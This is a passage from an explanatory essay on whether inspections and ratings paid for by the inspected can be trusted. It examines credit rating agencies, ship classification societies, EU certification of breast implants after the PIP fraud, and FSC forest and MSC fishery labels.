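A competitor paid by investors, the small American agency Egan-Jones, had a different effect. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of 588 firms before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. The CFA Institute's digest of the study (2014) reports that S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades.

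S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones had given a lower rating than S&P's. This suggests that S&P feared being caught overlooking bad news. Fitch gave issuers another agency to hire, whereas Egan-Jones did not compete for S&P's fees and made a flattering rating easier to detect.

### Why mortgage securities were different

From the late 1990s, banks increasingly pooled thousands of home loans and sold bonds that paid out as the borrowers repaid. They divided each pool into slices. Holders of the senior slice were paid first, and holders of the junior slices took the first losses. Banks also pooled slices from several deals and divided the new pools into slices, creating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

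The rating agency's main decision was how large the cushion had to be for the senior slice to be rated AAA. In a hypothetical example, one agency requires a 20 per cent cushion for a bank's $1 billion pool, and another requires 15 per cent. By choosing the second agency, the bank can sell $850 million of AAA bonds instead of $800 million. If buyers of AAA bonds accept interest 3 percentage points lower than buyers of junior slices, the bank saves $1.5 million a year on the extra $50 million.

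Before hiring an agency, banks showed a planned deal to several, got a preliminary view from each and gave the work to the one that suited them. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* includes the complaint that the market "penalizes quality by awarding rating mandates based on the lowest credit enhancement", meaning the smallest cushion against losses. An agency that lost the work could rarely publish a stricter rating of its own, because the issuer could withhold the loan data.

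The agencies also depended on far fewer customers for mortgage securities than for ordinary bonds. Thousands of companies and governments issue ordinary bonds, but White reports that about a dozen issuers accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of mortgage securities, an average of around 7 per cent of the market each. The same banks kept returning with new deals, and profit margins were higher than on ordinary bonds. Moody's total revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn think that much of the industry's growth came from structured products, which include these mortgage securities and CDOs. Mathis and colleagues' model predicts that reputation will fail under these conditions.

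By mid-2009, 90 per cent of the CDOs from 2005 to 2007 that S&P had rated AAA had lost that rating, and 80 per cent were below investment grade. Among simpler mortgage securities initially rated AAA, 63 per cent had been downgraded and 52 per cent were below investment grade.

### Were the models simply wrong?

An honest agency could also have made a terrible mistake. Lenders, investors and raters widely believed that house prices would only rise. If they did, a borrower who lost a job could sell the house at a profit and repay the loan, so almost any pool of mortgages would be safe. Experience seemed to confirm this. From 1999 to 2005 Fannie Mae, a huge government-sponsored buyer of mortgages, lost only 0.01 per cent a year on its loans, though most of these were to reliable borrowers. The agencies had decades of experience with company bonds but little with these new securities.

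White accepts that this shared mistake about house prices would probably have produced optimistic ratings anyway. But he also cites several statistical studies which found that issuers shopped for ratings and got more favourable ones as a result. The mistake would explain why ratings were generally too high, but not why shopping raised them further.

The two causes probably reinforced each other. While prices were rising, an agency that adopted a more cautious model would have lost deals at once, and there would have been no defaults to show that it was right. The agencies therefore had a commercial reason not to look hard for the flaw in their models.

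In the agencies' defence, the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) points out that lower-rated securities defaulted more often over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. So the agencies ranked the risks in roughly the right order. But this ranking was little help to a bank whose regulator treated every AAA bond as safe, because the bank needed AAA to mean the same level of risk on a mortgage security as on a company bond.

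Fees are a weaker explanation for another common complaint, that agencies downgrade too late. Enron's bonds were investment grade until five days before it went bankrupt in 2001, and Lehman Brothers' bonds were still investment grade on the morning of its bankruptcy in 2008. White notes that agencies were already slow in the 1930s, when investors paid them, and that they are also slow to upgrade. Agencies deliberately ignore changes they expect to be temporary. But S&P became more responsive after Egan-Jones arrived, so some of the delay seems to have been avoidable.

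### Could investors pay again?

A large advantage of having issuers pay is that everyone sees the rating at the same time and for free. If investors paid, subscribers would see it first, and others might free ride. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, find that having investors pay is efficient if free riding can be prevented, but that otherwise too little information is produced. In a model by Bongaerts (2019), *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, raters paid by investors are more accurate but cannot dominate the market, partly because other investors free ride. After two small American agencies that charged investors changed hands in 2010, their new owners began moving them towards charging issuers, which is consistent with these models.

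Investors also have a stake in ratings. A fund that holds a bond doesn't want it downgraded, while a fund that has bet against it does. A fund whose rules require safe bonds may want a high rating on a risky one because it pays more interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports at least three occasions when Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones, learned whether a client would gain or lose if a bond's price rose. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which investors seeking extra interest would want. The study is a draft and covers only one agency, but it gives a reason to doubt that changing who pays would be enough to prevent conflicts of interest.

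### The American plan for an assignment board

Another reform would let issuers keep paying for ratings but stop them from choosing which agency gives the first one. Several economists proposed this independently in 2009. In the version White describes, a public board would keep a list of qualified agencies and pick one at random to give each structured product its first rating. The issuer would pay that agency and could also hire others, but it could no longer avoid the first agency's rating.

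Congress took up the idea in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC had to study an assignment system and then introduce one, unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better. In December 2012 a report by the SEC's staff set out three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing disclosure rule, and new ways of paying agencies. According to the law firm Orrick, the report suggested a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in May 2013 but did not create the board.

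The law allowed the SEC to do nothing, and the plan had difficulties. White, who had helped devise the plan, warned that the board would have to judge which agencies were competent and whether a new rating method was an improvement or a gimmick. It would also have to set the fee, since an issuer with no choice of agency could not bargain over it. If politicians gained influence over the board, agencies would try to please the board instead of the issuers. Such a board would need careful design, but these difficulties don't make issuers better judges of who should rate their bonds.

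### Disclosure, supervision and rotation

The disclosure rule, which the SEC adopted in 2009, is meant to make inflated ratings easier to expose. An issuer that hires an agency to rate a structured product must offer the same data to other recognised agencies, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings. The public still has no right to the data. The aim is, in effect, for competitors to do what Egan-Jones did to S&P. But a competitor that publishes an unsolicited rating must do the full analysis without a fee and may annoy a future client.

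Dodd-Frank also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, so that fewer investors would have to rely on them. The SEC now examines every recognised agency each year, and its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the latest findings, from April 2026.

The European Union went further in regulating the agencies. It began to register them in 2009, and in 2011 it gave the European Securities and Markets Authority direct power to supervise and fine them. A 2013 law requires issuers of structured products to hire two agencies. It also normally requires an agency to stop rating a bank's new repackaged securities after four years. This rotation rule applies only to products such as CDOs built from other securitised debt, and the EU has since banned most new ones, so the rule has barely been tested.

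There is some evidence for rotating rating agencies. Mählmann's *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than similar firms, but did not default less often. Investors also demanded a discount on these firms' bonds. Rotation would end such relationships before they grew too close. However, the issuer would still choose the next agency, and might choose the most lenient.

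Outside pressure seems to help. The study of government bond ratings found that stronger regulation reduced agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win market share. For company bonds, it now appears to matter less whether investors or issuers pay than the 1974 evidence might suggest. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with the three large agencies and found that neither way of paying consistently gave stricter or more accurate ratings. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, but S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

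## How reliable are ship and product inspections paid for by the inspected?

Ship inspection, like credit rating, began as a service to the people who bore the risk. In 1760 marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to assess ships that owners wanted insured. In its register, the committee rated each hull's condition with a vowel from A to U and its equipment as good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the words for equipment, and the best ships were rated "A1". The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which represents the largest of today's inspectors, describes this history in *Classification societies* (2022).

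Shipowners now choose and pay the classification societies that inspect their ships. The large societies have a good record, even though this arrangement seems as risky as letting a bank choose who rates its mortgage securities. This is probably because many other people check the same ships and lose money when one sinks. Few people checked the breast implants that private bodies certified for the European market, and a French manufacturer sold fraudulent ones for nearly ten years.

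### One surveyor, two jobs

A classification society writes technical rules for a ship's hull, engines, steering and power supply, and checks ships against them. Its surveyors approve the plans, attend the construction and then inspect the ship throughout its life. Each five-year cycle includes annual surveys, a closer one about halfway through and a "special survey" at the end, which can take weeks and includes measuring the thickness of the steel by ultrasound. A ship that passes is "in class". More than 50 organisations offer this service, but IACS's members class over 90 per cent of the tonnage in international trade.

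Societies also issue certificates for governments. The country that registers a ship, its flag state, must make sure the ship complies with international treaties on safety and pollution. Many flag states have too few experts to inspect ships around the world, so they authorise a society to do it. The surveyor usually does both jobs on the same visit, and the owner pays.

IACS warns that a class certificate does not guarantee that a ship is seaworthy. A surveyor might board the ship only once in twelve months, and examines a sample of the structure chosen according to the ship's age and likely weak points. Between visits, the classification society depends on the owner to report damage, and an owner who expects an expensive repair order has a reason not to report it.

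### What an owner loses without class

If an owner misses a survey deadline, the society suspends the ship's class and withdraws it after six months. The society also informs the flag state, which generally cancels the ship's construction and equipment certificates. Without these, the ship cannot lawfully trade between countries.

The owner can lose insurance too. The London market's standard hull terms end cover automatically when a ship loses its class, or when the owner changes classification society without the insurers' agreement. Under its standard cargo terms, the agreed premium applies only to cargo on ships classed with an IACS member, except for ships in a country's own coastal trade. Lenders and charterers, the companies that hire ships, also consider class.

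The parties who rely on these inspections have more reason to care how good the inspector is than many buyers of AAA bonds did, because an insurer has to pay if the ship is wrecked.

### Taking a ship to another society

An owner who dislikes a repair order may look for a more lenient classification society. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) makes this harder. Suppose a society tells the owner of an 18-year-old tanker to replace corroded deck plating by June, and in July the owner applies to another IACS member without having done the work. The new society must notify the old one within two working days. The old one then has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and repairs. Because the ship is over 15 years old, the new society can't issue even an interim certificate until the old one has cleared everything on the list. For a younger ship, the new society may clear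 the overdue items itself.

The procedure protects a strict society from losing a client before the client has made the required repairs. It does less to prevent certification shopping in general, since the owner can still make the repairs and then move in the hope of a more lenient survey next time. It binds only the societies under an audit scheme that IACS adopted in 1991. An owner can leave for a society outside the scheme if the flag state and the insurers will accept that society.

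Flag states can close some of these gaps. Liberia's ships account for more port inspections in Europe than any other country's. The Liberia Maritime Authority's *Change of Class* (September 2025) required the classification society a ship was leaving to clear overdue items, whatever the ship's age.

### The second inspection

Governments may inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain any that are unsafe. These inspections act as a back-check on classification societies, a repeat inspection by someone else that tests whether the first inspector reported truthfully. The shipowner does not choose the port inspector, who works for the port's government.

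The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) coordinates port state control inspections for most of Europe's coastal states and Canada. Its members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships in 688 of them, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). In roughly 100 of those detentions, inspectors held a classification society responsible for at least one fault. The Paris MoU publishes each society's three-year record.

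| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions attributed to the society | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% |
| DNV (Norway) | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% |
| Lloyd's Register (Britain) | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% |
| RINA (Italy) | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.14% |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.60% |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.03% |
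| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.66% |

The Bulgarian Register's rate is 28 times DNV's. Owners choose and pay both societies, so payment by the inspected cannot by itself explain the difference. Some of it probably comes from the ships, because a society with worse ships has more faults to miss. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8 per cent of inspections and container ships in 2.0 per cent. Owners of bad ships may also seek out lenient societies, so leniency may be part of the reason a society has worse ships. Chance also matters for the smallest societies. With two fewer detentions, the Bulgarian Register would have ranked as medium instead of low.

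The ranking is lenient towards large societies. It compares each society with a benchmark of 2 per cent and allows a statistical margin on either side. DNV could have had twelve times as many attributed detentions and still stayed in the top group. The ranking therefore identifies the worst societies but puts little pressure on the best, although anyone can compare the raw numbers.

A classification society still benefits financially from a good record. IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* notes that the latest results count towards each ship's risk profile from July 2026. That profile determines how often inspectors come aboard. In *PRS once again among the highest-ranked recognized organizations*, the Polish Register of Shipping advertises its "High Performance" rank. For the owner of a sound ship, a strict society can mean fewer delays in port. A society that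 passes bad ships may therefore lose its good clients, which gives it a reason to be strict rather than lenient.

The share of inspections that ended in detention has risen for two years running, to 4.18 per cent, and is well above its pre-pandemic level. The Paris MoU also reports a measurable decline in the quality of some classification societies. Port inspections miss the substandard ships that now pass through European waters without entering port, some of them under false flags or with fraudulent certificates. The owners of these ships have in effect chosen to have no oversight.

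### European recognition

Under a 2009 regulation, European Union countries may delegate flag-state work only to classification societies that the European Commission has recognised. The Commission reassesses each society at least every two years. It can withdraw recognition or fine a society up to 5 per cent of its average annual turnover from work covered by the regulation.

The regulation also forbids a recognised society to depend substantially on a single company for its revenue, which directly addresses the problem of the large client. A regulator can fine a society without stopping any voyages, but it might hesitate to withdraw recognition from a society with thousands of ships because that would disrupt the shipowners' business.

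### The *Erika*

The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker flying the Maltese flag, broke up off Brittany in December 1999 with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. RINA had certified it for both the owner and Malta. Court-appointed experts in France found that severe corrosion in the ballast tanks, which hold seawater to steady the ship, had made the collapse inevitable. They thought RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion during its surveys that year, according to ITIC's *ERIKA* (2024).

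The French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution. They also convicted Total, the oil company that had chartered the *Erika*, and representatives of the ship's owner and manager. Total had its own system for checking tankers. According to a summary of the judgment in the CML CMI Database, the court found that a proper check would have shown the ship to be unfit for Atlantic storms. So Total, which relied on the ship's certification, also failed to check it properly, even though it had money at stake and the means to inspect.

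An international treaty on oil pollution directs most claims to the shipowner and protects others who served the ship, unless they acted recklessly. In 2012 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, ruled that this protection could in principle cover classification societies, but that one such society, RINA, had lost it by acting recklessly (summarised in IOPC Funds, 2013). RINA paid €35.8 million, about 7 per cent of the estimated damage.

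### The *Prestige*

Three years later the *Prestige*, a tanker of similar age that ABS had classed all its life, broke up off Spain and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil. Spain sued ABS in New York for about $5 billion. According to ITIC's *PRESTIGE*, the trial court refused to hold that a classification society owes a duty to every coastal state that a failed ship might harm, calling this an "unwarranted expansion" of liability.

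The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, left the question of duty open in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012). It assumed that the duty existed but found too little evidence that ABS had been reckless. Spain had conceded that societies were exempt from liability for ordinary negligence. American courts have been reluctant to treat a society as the insurer of the ships it inspects. In a 1993 case, for example, an owner claimed $264 million from ABS over a survey that cost $85,000.

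According to the judgment, two months after the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed that the leading classification societies jointly adopt stricter rules for old tankers, and announced that the changes were needed immediately. The other societies rejected some of the changes, postponed some and narrowed others. ABS did not introduce any of these on its own. The court did not examine whether ABS feared losing clients, but a society that acted alone would have imposed stricter rules on owners of old tankers than its competitors did.

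The societies did accept a change requiring two surveyors at a special survey. It took effect on 1 July 2001, six weeks after the *Prestige* had finished its last special survey with one surveyor at a time. Another proposed change, yearly inspection of ballast tanks in older ships, would not have helped because it did not cover tanks that could hold either cargo or ballast, and the structure failed in one of those. Surveyors had not inspected that tank at the last annual survey, six months before the ship sank.

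ABS also had a subsidiary that sold computer analyses of where a ship's structure was likely to weaken. It had analysed two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the *Prestige*. The *Prestige*'s owners never bought an analysis, and ABS did not give its surveyors the results for the other two ships. Spain argued that this was reckless. ABS's former chief surveyor replied that cargo, routes and water temperature make even sister ships age differently, and the court found no evidence that the three had similar operating histories. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited the financial interests of a group that sold the analysis ship by ship.

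France and the IOPC Funds, which had paid compensation for the spill, sued ABS in Bordeaux. ABS claimed the immunity of the Bahamas, the flag state for which it had issued certificates. The Cour de cassation rejected this in 2019 because the case concerned ABS's classification work for the owner, which it treated as separate from certification for a state (CML CMI Database). ABS also relied on the *Erika* ruling to argue that the pollution treaty covered classification societies. In February 2025 the Bordeaux court applied the treaty's six-year limit and dismissed both claims as too late. The French courts had not yet considered, 22 years after the wreck, whether ABS surveyed the ship badly. Both claimants appealed (IOPC Funds, *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC*, 2025).

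Courts have narrowed immunity elsewhere too. More than 1,000 people died when the ferry *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea in 2006. Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel* reports that the EU's Court of Justice let survivors and relatives sue RINA companies in Italian courts, although the ship flew Panama's flag.

The threat of damages probably makes a classification society only slightly more careful, because a court may award tens of millions or nothing, perhaps decades after the survey. In the short run, a society that has missed serious corrosion has more to fear from insurers, port authorities and flag states, which can act without proving recklessness.

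### Breast implants and notified bodies

The EU uses a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer of anything riskier than a simple bandage normally needs a certificate from a notified body, a private or public organisation that a national government has authorised. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which can be in any EU country.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under certificates from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. From about 2001, PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved documents. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud when they visited the factory in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A French court later sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas,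 to prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland's main task was to assess PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for design, production and testing. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the business records or had an implant tested. The records might have revealed the fraud, because PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made.

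In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. It had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A dishonest manufacturer could exploit this rule, since a certifier that looked only at what it was shown was unlikely to find such evidence.

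National courts then reached different results, as they had over the tankers. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in another case in 2020 it held that a notified body could in principle owe damages to patients. In France, the Cour de cassation overturned a ruling that had favoured TÜV Rheinland in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021. The company has maintained that PIP deceived it too, which is true, but patients needed a certifier able to detect such deception.

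The EU began to tighten its rules in 2013. Before then, each government decided largely by itself which bodies to authorise, and bodies authorised by a lenient government could issue certificates for the whole European market. Since then, experts from the Commission and other countries have joined the assessments of these bodies. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 went further by requiring surprise audits at least once every five years, with tests on samples from production, and barring notified bodies from tying assessors' pay to the results. It also required manufacturers to disclose whether another body had refused their application, which makes it easier to spot those shopping around for a lenient one.

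The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. The stricter rules also left too few notified bodies for the work, and in 2023 the EU gave makers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. The extension kept useful devices available to patients, but it also let some products stay on the market longer without review under the new rules.

### What a second inspector can see

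TÜV Rheinland and the classification societies had much the same fee arrangement, so the difference in their records must come largely from other conditions. When a tanker breaks up, people know within hours which ship it was and which society classed it. A ruptured implant can pass for an ordinary complication, and it takes reports from many surgeons to show a pattern. The patients who relied on PIP's certificate risked their health but had no way to test the silicone, and no insurer had refused to cover a factory because it distrusted the certifier.

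But having money at stake was not enough on its own. The *Erika* and the *Prestige* both had insurers, and Total had its own inspection system. Repeat inspection by an independent authority seems to be the stronger protection. It produces thousands of comparable results a year without waiting for a ship to sink, and an inspection of this kind ended the PIP fraud.

A second inspection gives a certifier reason to be careful only about what the second inspector is likely to examine. Port inspectors have limited time, and the faults they record most often include defective fire doors and dirty engine rooms. Inspectors seldom climb into the tanks of a loaded tanker, which is where both the *Erika* and the *Prestige* began to fail.

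## How strict are forest and fishery labels paid for by producers?

Labels on wood and fish lack much of the outside pressure that keeps the large ship inspectors careful. If inspectors pass a corroded ship, it may sink and its insurers may lose money. A plank from a badly managed forest holds up a shelf as well as any other, so the buyer never learns that its label was false, and no insurer loses money over it.

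The best-known labels belong to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), both non-profit organisations. MSC-certified fish stocks are on average healthier than uncertified ones, though some are smaller than they should be. FSC certification seems to have helped large mammals in Central African logging forests, but studies disagree on whether it slows deforestation. FSC has no routine way to check that the wood sold under its label came from a certified forest.

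### Who pays whom

A logging company or fishing fleet chooses an accredited certifier and pays it for an assessment and regular audits. Most sawmills, processors and wholesalers that later own the goods do the same, because they need a chain-of-custody certificate, which states that a company keeps certified material separate from other material. FSC and MSC write the standards and leave the audits to the certifiers.

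FSC is funded by a yearly fee for each certificate. It bills the certifiers, who pass the cost on to their clients. According to FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2023), the fee is a base amount plus a charge for every million dollars of forest-product turnover above the minimum for the client's size class. The smallest fee was $91 a year in January 2024, according to BM TRADA's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF) Update*. In its *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2025), FSC announced a further rise of 5.7 per cent for January 2026, in line with world inflation.

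MSC earns its money from companies that use its blue logo. They pay an annual fee of £200 to £4,000, depending on their sales, plus a royalty that starts at 0.5 per cent of the wholesale value of labelled products. A company that sells £10 million of labelled fish fingers would pay £54,000. MSC lowers the royalty in steps to 0.3 per cent for sales above £40 million to encourage its largest partners to label more.

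| | FSC, 2024 | MSC, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $81.0 million | £36.9 million |
| Main source | Yearly fees on certificates | Logo licensing |
| Main source's share of income | 86% | 93% |
| Donations' share of income | Less than 0.1% | 1.9% |

The figures come from FSC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) and MSC's *Annual Report 2025-26*.

Certifiers have a reason to be lenient because they want to keep their clients. FSC and MSC have a separate conflict of interest that would remain even if every certifier were honest. Under a stricter standard, fewer forests and fleets pass, fewer products carry the logo and the scheme earns less. MSC also relies on some very large fisheries. The Alaska pollock fleet caught nearly 1.5 million tonnes in 2024, close to a tenth of the catch in MSC's programme, so a rule that excluded pollock would be expensive for MSC.

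There are also good reasons to expand a label. Suppose a strict standard halves the damage from logging but covers only 5 per cent of the world's forests, while a milder one cuts the damage by a fifth and covers 20 per cent. If damage is spread evenly, the strict standard prevents 2.5 per cent of it and the milder one 4 per cent. Someone who cares only about forests could therefore choose the milder standard. But the milder standard also brings in more money, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was chosen to protect forests or to raise income.

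MSC's spending reflects its interest in growth. It spent 23 per cent of its budget on policy and the standard, and 64 per cent on public awareness, commercial work and outreach to fisheries. It also puts 5 per cent of its royalties into a fund that helps fisheries improve, including some that hope to be certified. The grants may well be good for the sea, and they also create future suppliers of labelled fish.

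### Passing with known faults

An MSC certifier scores a fishery on more than two dozen indicators, grouped under the health of the stock, the effect on the ecosystem and the quality of management. The fishery must score at least 60 out of 100 on every indicator and average at least 80 in each group. If an indicator scores between 60 and 80, the fishery can carry the label for years with this known fault, but the certifier sets a condition for improvement, normally with a deadline within the five-year life of the certificate.

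Defenders of the label say it gives fleets a reason to fix such faults. MSC counts 675 improvements in the past three years, such as better protection for seabirds or new catch limits. Some of these would have happened anyway, for instance because a government changed its rules.

Conservation groups that think a certifier has been too generous can file a formal objection, which goes to an independent adjudicator. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian and colleagues, 2013) examined the 19 objections filed by then, only one of which stopped a fishery from being certified. Christian and colleagues concluded that MSC's principles were too lenient and gave certifiers and adjudicators too much room for interpretation.

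Several of them worked for groups that had filed objections, and a low success rate could also mean that the objections were weak. But the procedure favours the certifier. The adjudicator mainly asks whether any reasonable certifier could have given the disputed score, and does not rescore the fishery. An objector may also have to pay up to £5,000. Gutiérrez and Agnew, two scientists at MSC, replied in 2013 that objections had improved assessments even when the fishery passed. That is plausible, since a certifier that has to defend a score in public will document it better, but objections still rarely keep the label off a product. Even WWF, the conservation organisation that founded MSC with the food company Unilever, failed in 2020 to stop the first certificate for Atlantic bluefin tuna.

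### Are certified stocks overfished?

For each fish stock, scientists try to estimate the size that allows the largest catch year after year. Froese and Proelss (2012), in *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood*, compared 71 MSC-certified stocks with these estimates. Among those with enough data, 31 per cent were below the estimated size and were being fished too heavily to recover to it. Froese and Proelss still advised people to buy certified fish, because healthy, moderately fished stocks were three to four times as common among certified stocks as among others.

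The same year, *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2012) reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones and found that 74 per cent of the certified stocks were above the ideal size, against 44 per cent of the others. Gutiérrez and some of his co-authors worked for MSC.

The two results are closer than they look, because if 74 per cent of certified stocks were above the ideal size, about a quarter were below it. The dispute is largely about the word "overfished". MSC's scientists point out that even a perfectly managed stock varies naturally and is below its ideal size about half the time. Under many official definitions, a stock is therefore overfished only when it falls below half that size. If the ideal is 100,000 tonnes, a stock of 70,000 tonnes is overfished by Froese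 and Proelss's definition but not by these.

MSC's scientists have a good argument that natural variation can make a stock small, but such variation cannot explain Froese and Proelss's other finding, that fleets were still overfishing stocks that were already small. Shoppers who see a sustainable fish label would probably not expect that.

The better average also doesn't prove that certification improves stocks, because well-managed fisheries get certified more easily. In *Assessment of MSC-certified fish stocks in the Northeast Atlantic* (2016), Opitz, Froese and colleagues followed stocks after certification. About half of those with data were under too much fishing pressure in the first year, and neither the pressure nor the size of the stocks changed significantly afterwards. The better average in that region seems to come more from which fisheries were certified than from improvements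 after certification.

The best evidence that MSC's system can be strict is its treatment of mackerel. Countries around the northeast Atlantic could not agree on how to share the stock, and together they allowed catches well above scientific advice. In 2019 certifiers suspended every MSC certificate for the stock, and at the end of 2020 they suspended those for the region's blue whiting and its largest herring stock. MSC lost royalties on some of Europe's biggest fisheries, and certifiers annoyed many clients at once. A lenient verdict would have been hard to defend because government scientists had published both the advice and the catches.

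In March 2026, 624 fisheries held valid certificates and 39 were under suspension. The suspended fisheries supplied 0.1 per cent of the world's wild marine catch and the certified ones 18.4 per cent, so most of the suspended fisheries must be small. This may be entirely because large fleets can afford better science and management, but certifiers also have more to lose by suspending large fleets.

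MSC is revising its latest fisheries standard, published in 2022. Its chair wants the result to reflect both science and "the practical realities on the water". Fleets that would struggle under the 2022 version have an interest in how MSC interprets those realities, and so does MSC. The label's wording has also changed. Under new EU law, companies had until 27 September 2026 to put revised claims on MSC-labelled products sold in the EU, according to MSC's *EU green claims guidance for partners*.

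### Do certified forests fare better?

Certified forests differ from others in many ways before any auditor arrives. Their owners may be richer or live in countries with stricter laws. The more useful studies therefore compare certified forests with similar ones nearby, or follow both over time.

The clearest benefit is to wildlife. Zwerts and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, put camera traps in 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them certified. The cameras in certified areas recorded mammals over 100 kilograms, such as forest elephants, 2.7 times as often. Certified companies had closed old logging roads and guarded against poachers, which plausibly explains the difference. However, the study compared the areas only after certification, so some of these companies may have been more careful than their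 neighbours even before they were certified.

Results for deforestation are mixed. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, found that certification reduced deforestation by about 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) used similar methods in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* and found no measurable effect in Mexico. Villalobos, Coria and Nordén (2018), in *Has Forest Certification Reduced Forest Degradation in Sweden?*, found little sign that certification had changed how small private owners treated their forests.

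Deforestation is an incomplete test of FSC certification, because FSC mostly regulates how companies log forests that will remain forests. Satellites can miss a closed road or a spared nesting tree. FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) cites a study of 70 countries by Boubacar and Sissoko, which linked certification to greater forest cover, especially in lower-middle-income countries. But a government that encourages certification may also protect forests in other ways, and a comparison of whole countries cannot easily separate the effects of those protections from the effects of certification.

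### Labelled wood from elsewhere

A strict forest audit is of little use to a buyer whose wood came from another forest. Suppose a sawmill buys 1,000 cubic metres of certified timber and sells 3,000 with an FSC claim. One auditor reviews the sawmill's records, and another reviews those of a furniture maker it supplies. Each may see paperwork that looks correct, and nobody routinely compares the two sets of records, because companies do not report their trade volumes to FSC.

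Earthsight, a British group that investigates environmental crime, has repeatedly found suspect timber in supply chains for FSC-certified wood. In 2020 it reported that FSC-certified IKEA furniture contained wood felled illegally in Ukraine, according to Eco-Business' *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns*. More recently, Earthsight's *Watch your step! The Dutch decking built with suspect Amazon timber* traced purchases by two Dutch suppliers of FSC-certified wood to a Brazilian logging area linked to illegal activities.

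In October 2025 Earthsight estimated that fraudulent FSC products were worth $10 billion to $30 billion a year. Phil Guillery, FSC's integrity director until 2021, said that 20 to 30 per cent of claims had been false in his time. Mongabay could not verify Earthsight's figures (*FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations*, 2025), and FSC called Guillery's estimate unsubstantiated and out of date. Neither estimate comes from a random sample of labelled goods, and FSC does not collect the data needed to establish how much fraud there is.

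Laboratory tests offer firmer evidence about one product. World Forest ID, which checks where timber grew, tested 52 certified samples, mostly with FSC claims, and found that 46 per cent had a falsely stated origin. From this, Earthsight's *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025) calculates that the claims were false for 36 to 55 per cent of the FSC samples. According to Mongabay, experts suspected that birch in particular came from Russia and Belarus, where FSC certification ended after the invasion of Ukraine. Birch has an unusually high risk of fraud, so the result is weak evidence about other products, such as Swedish paper.

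Earthsight also notes that since 2022 the certified forest area has fallen by 30 per cent, while the number of companies licensed to handle FSC wood has risen by 37 per cent. FSC attributes the rise to demand. The figures raise suspicion but prove little, because many small traders can handle less wood than a few large ones.

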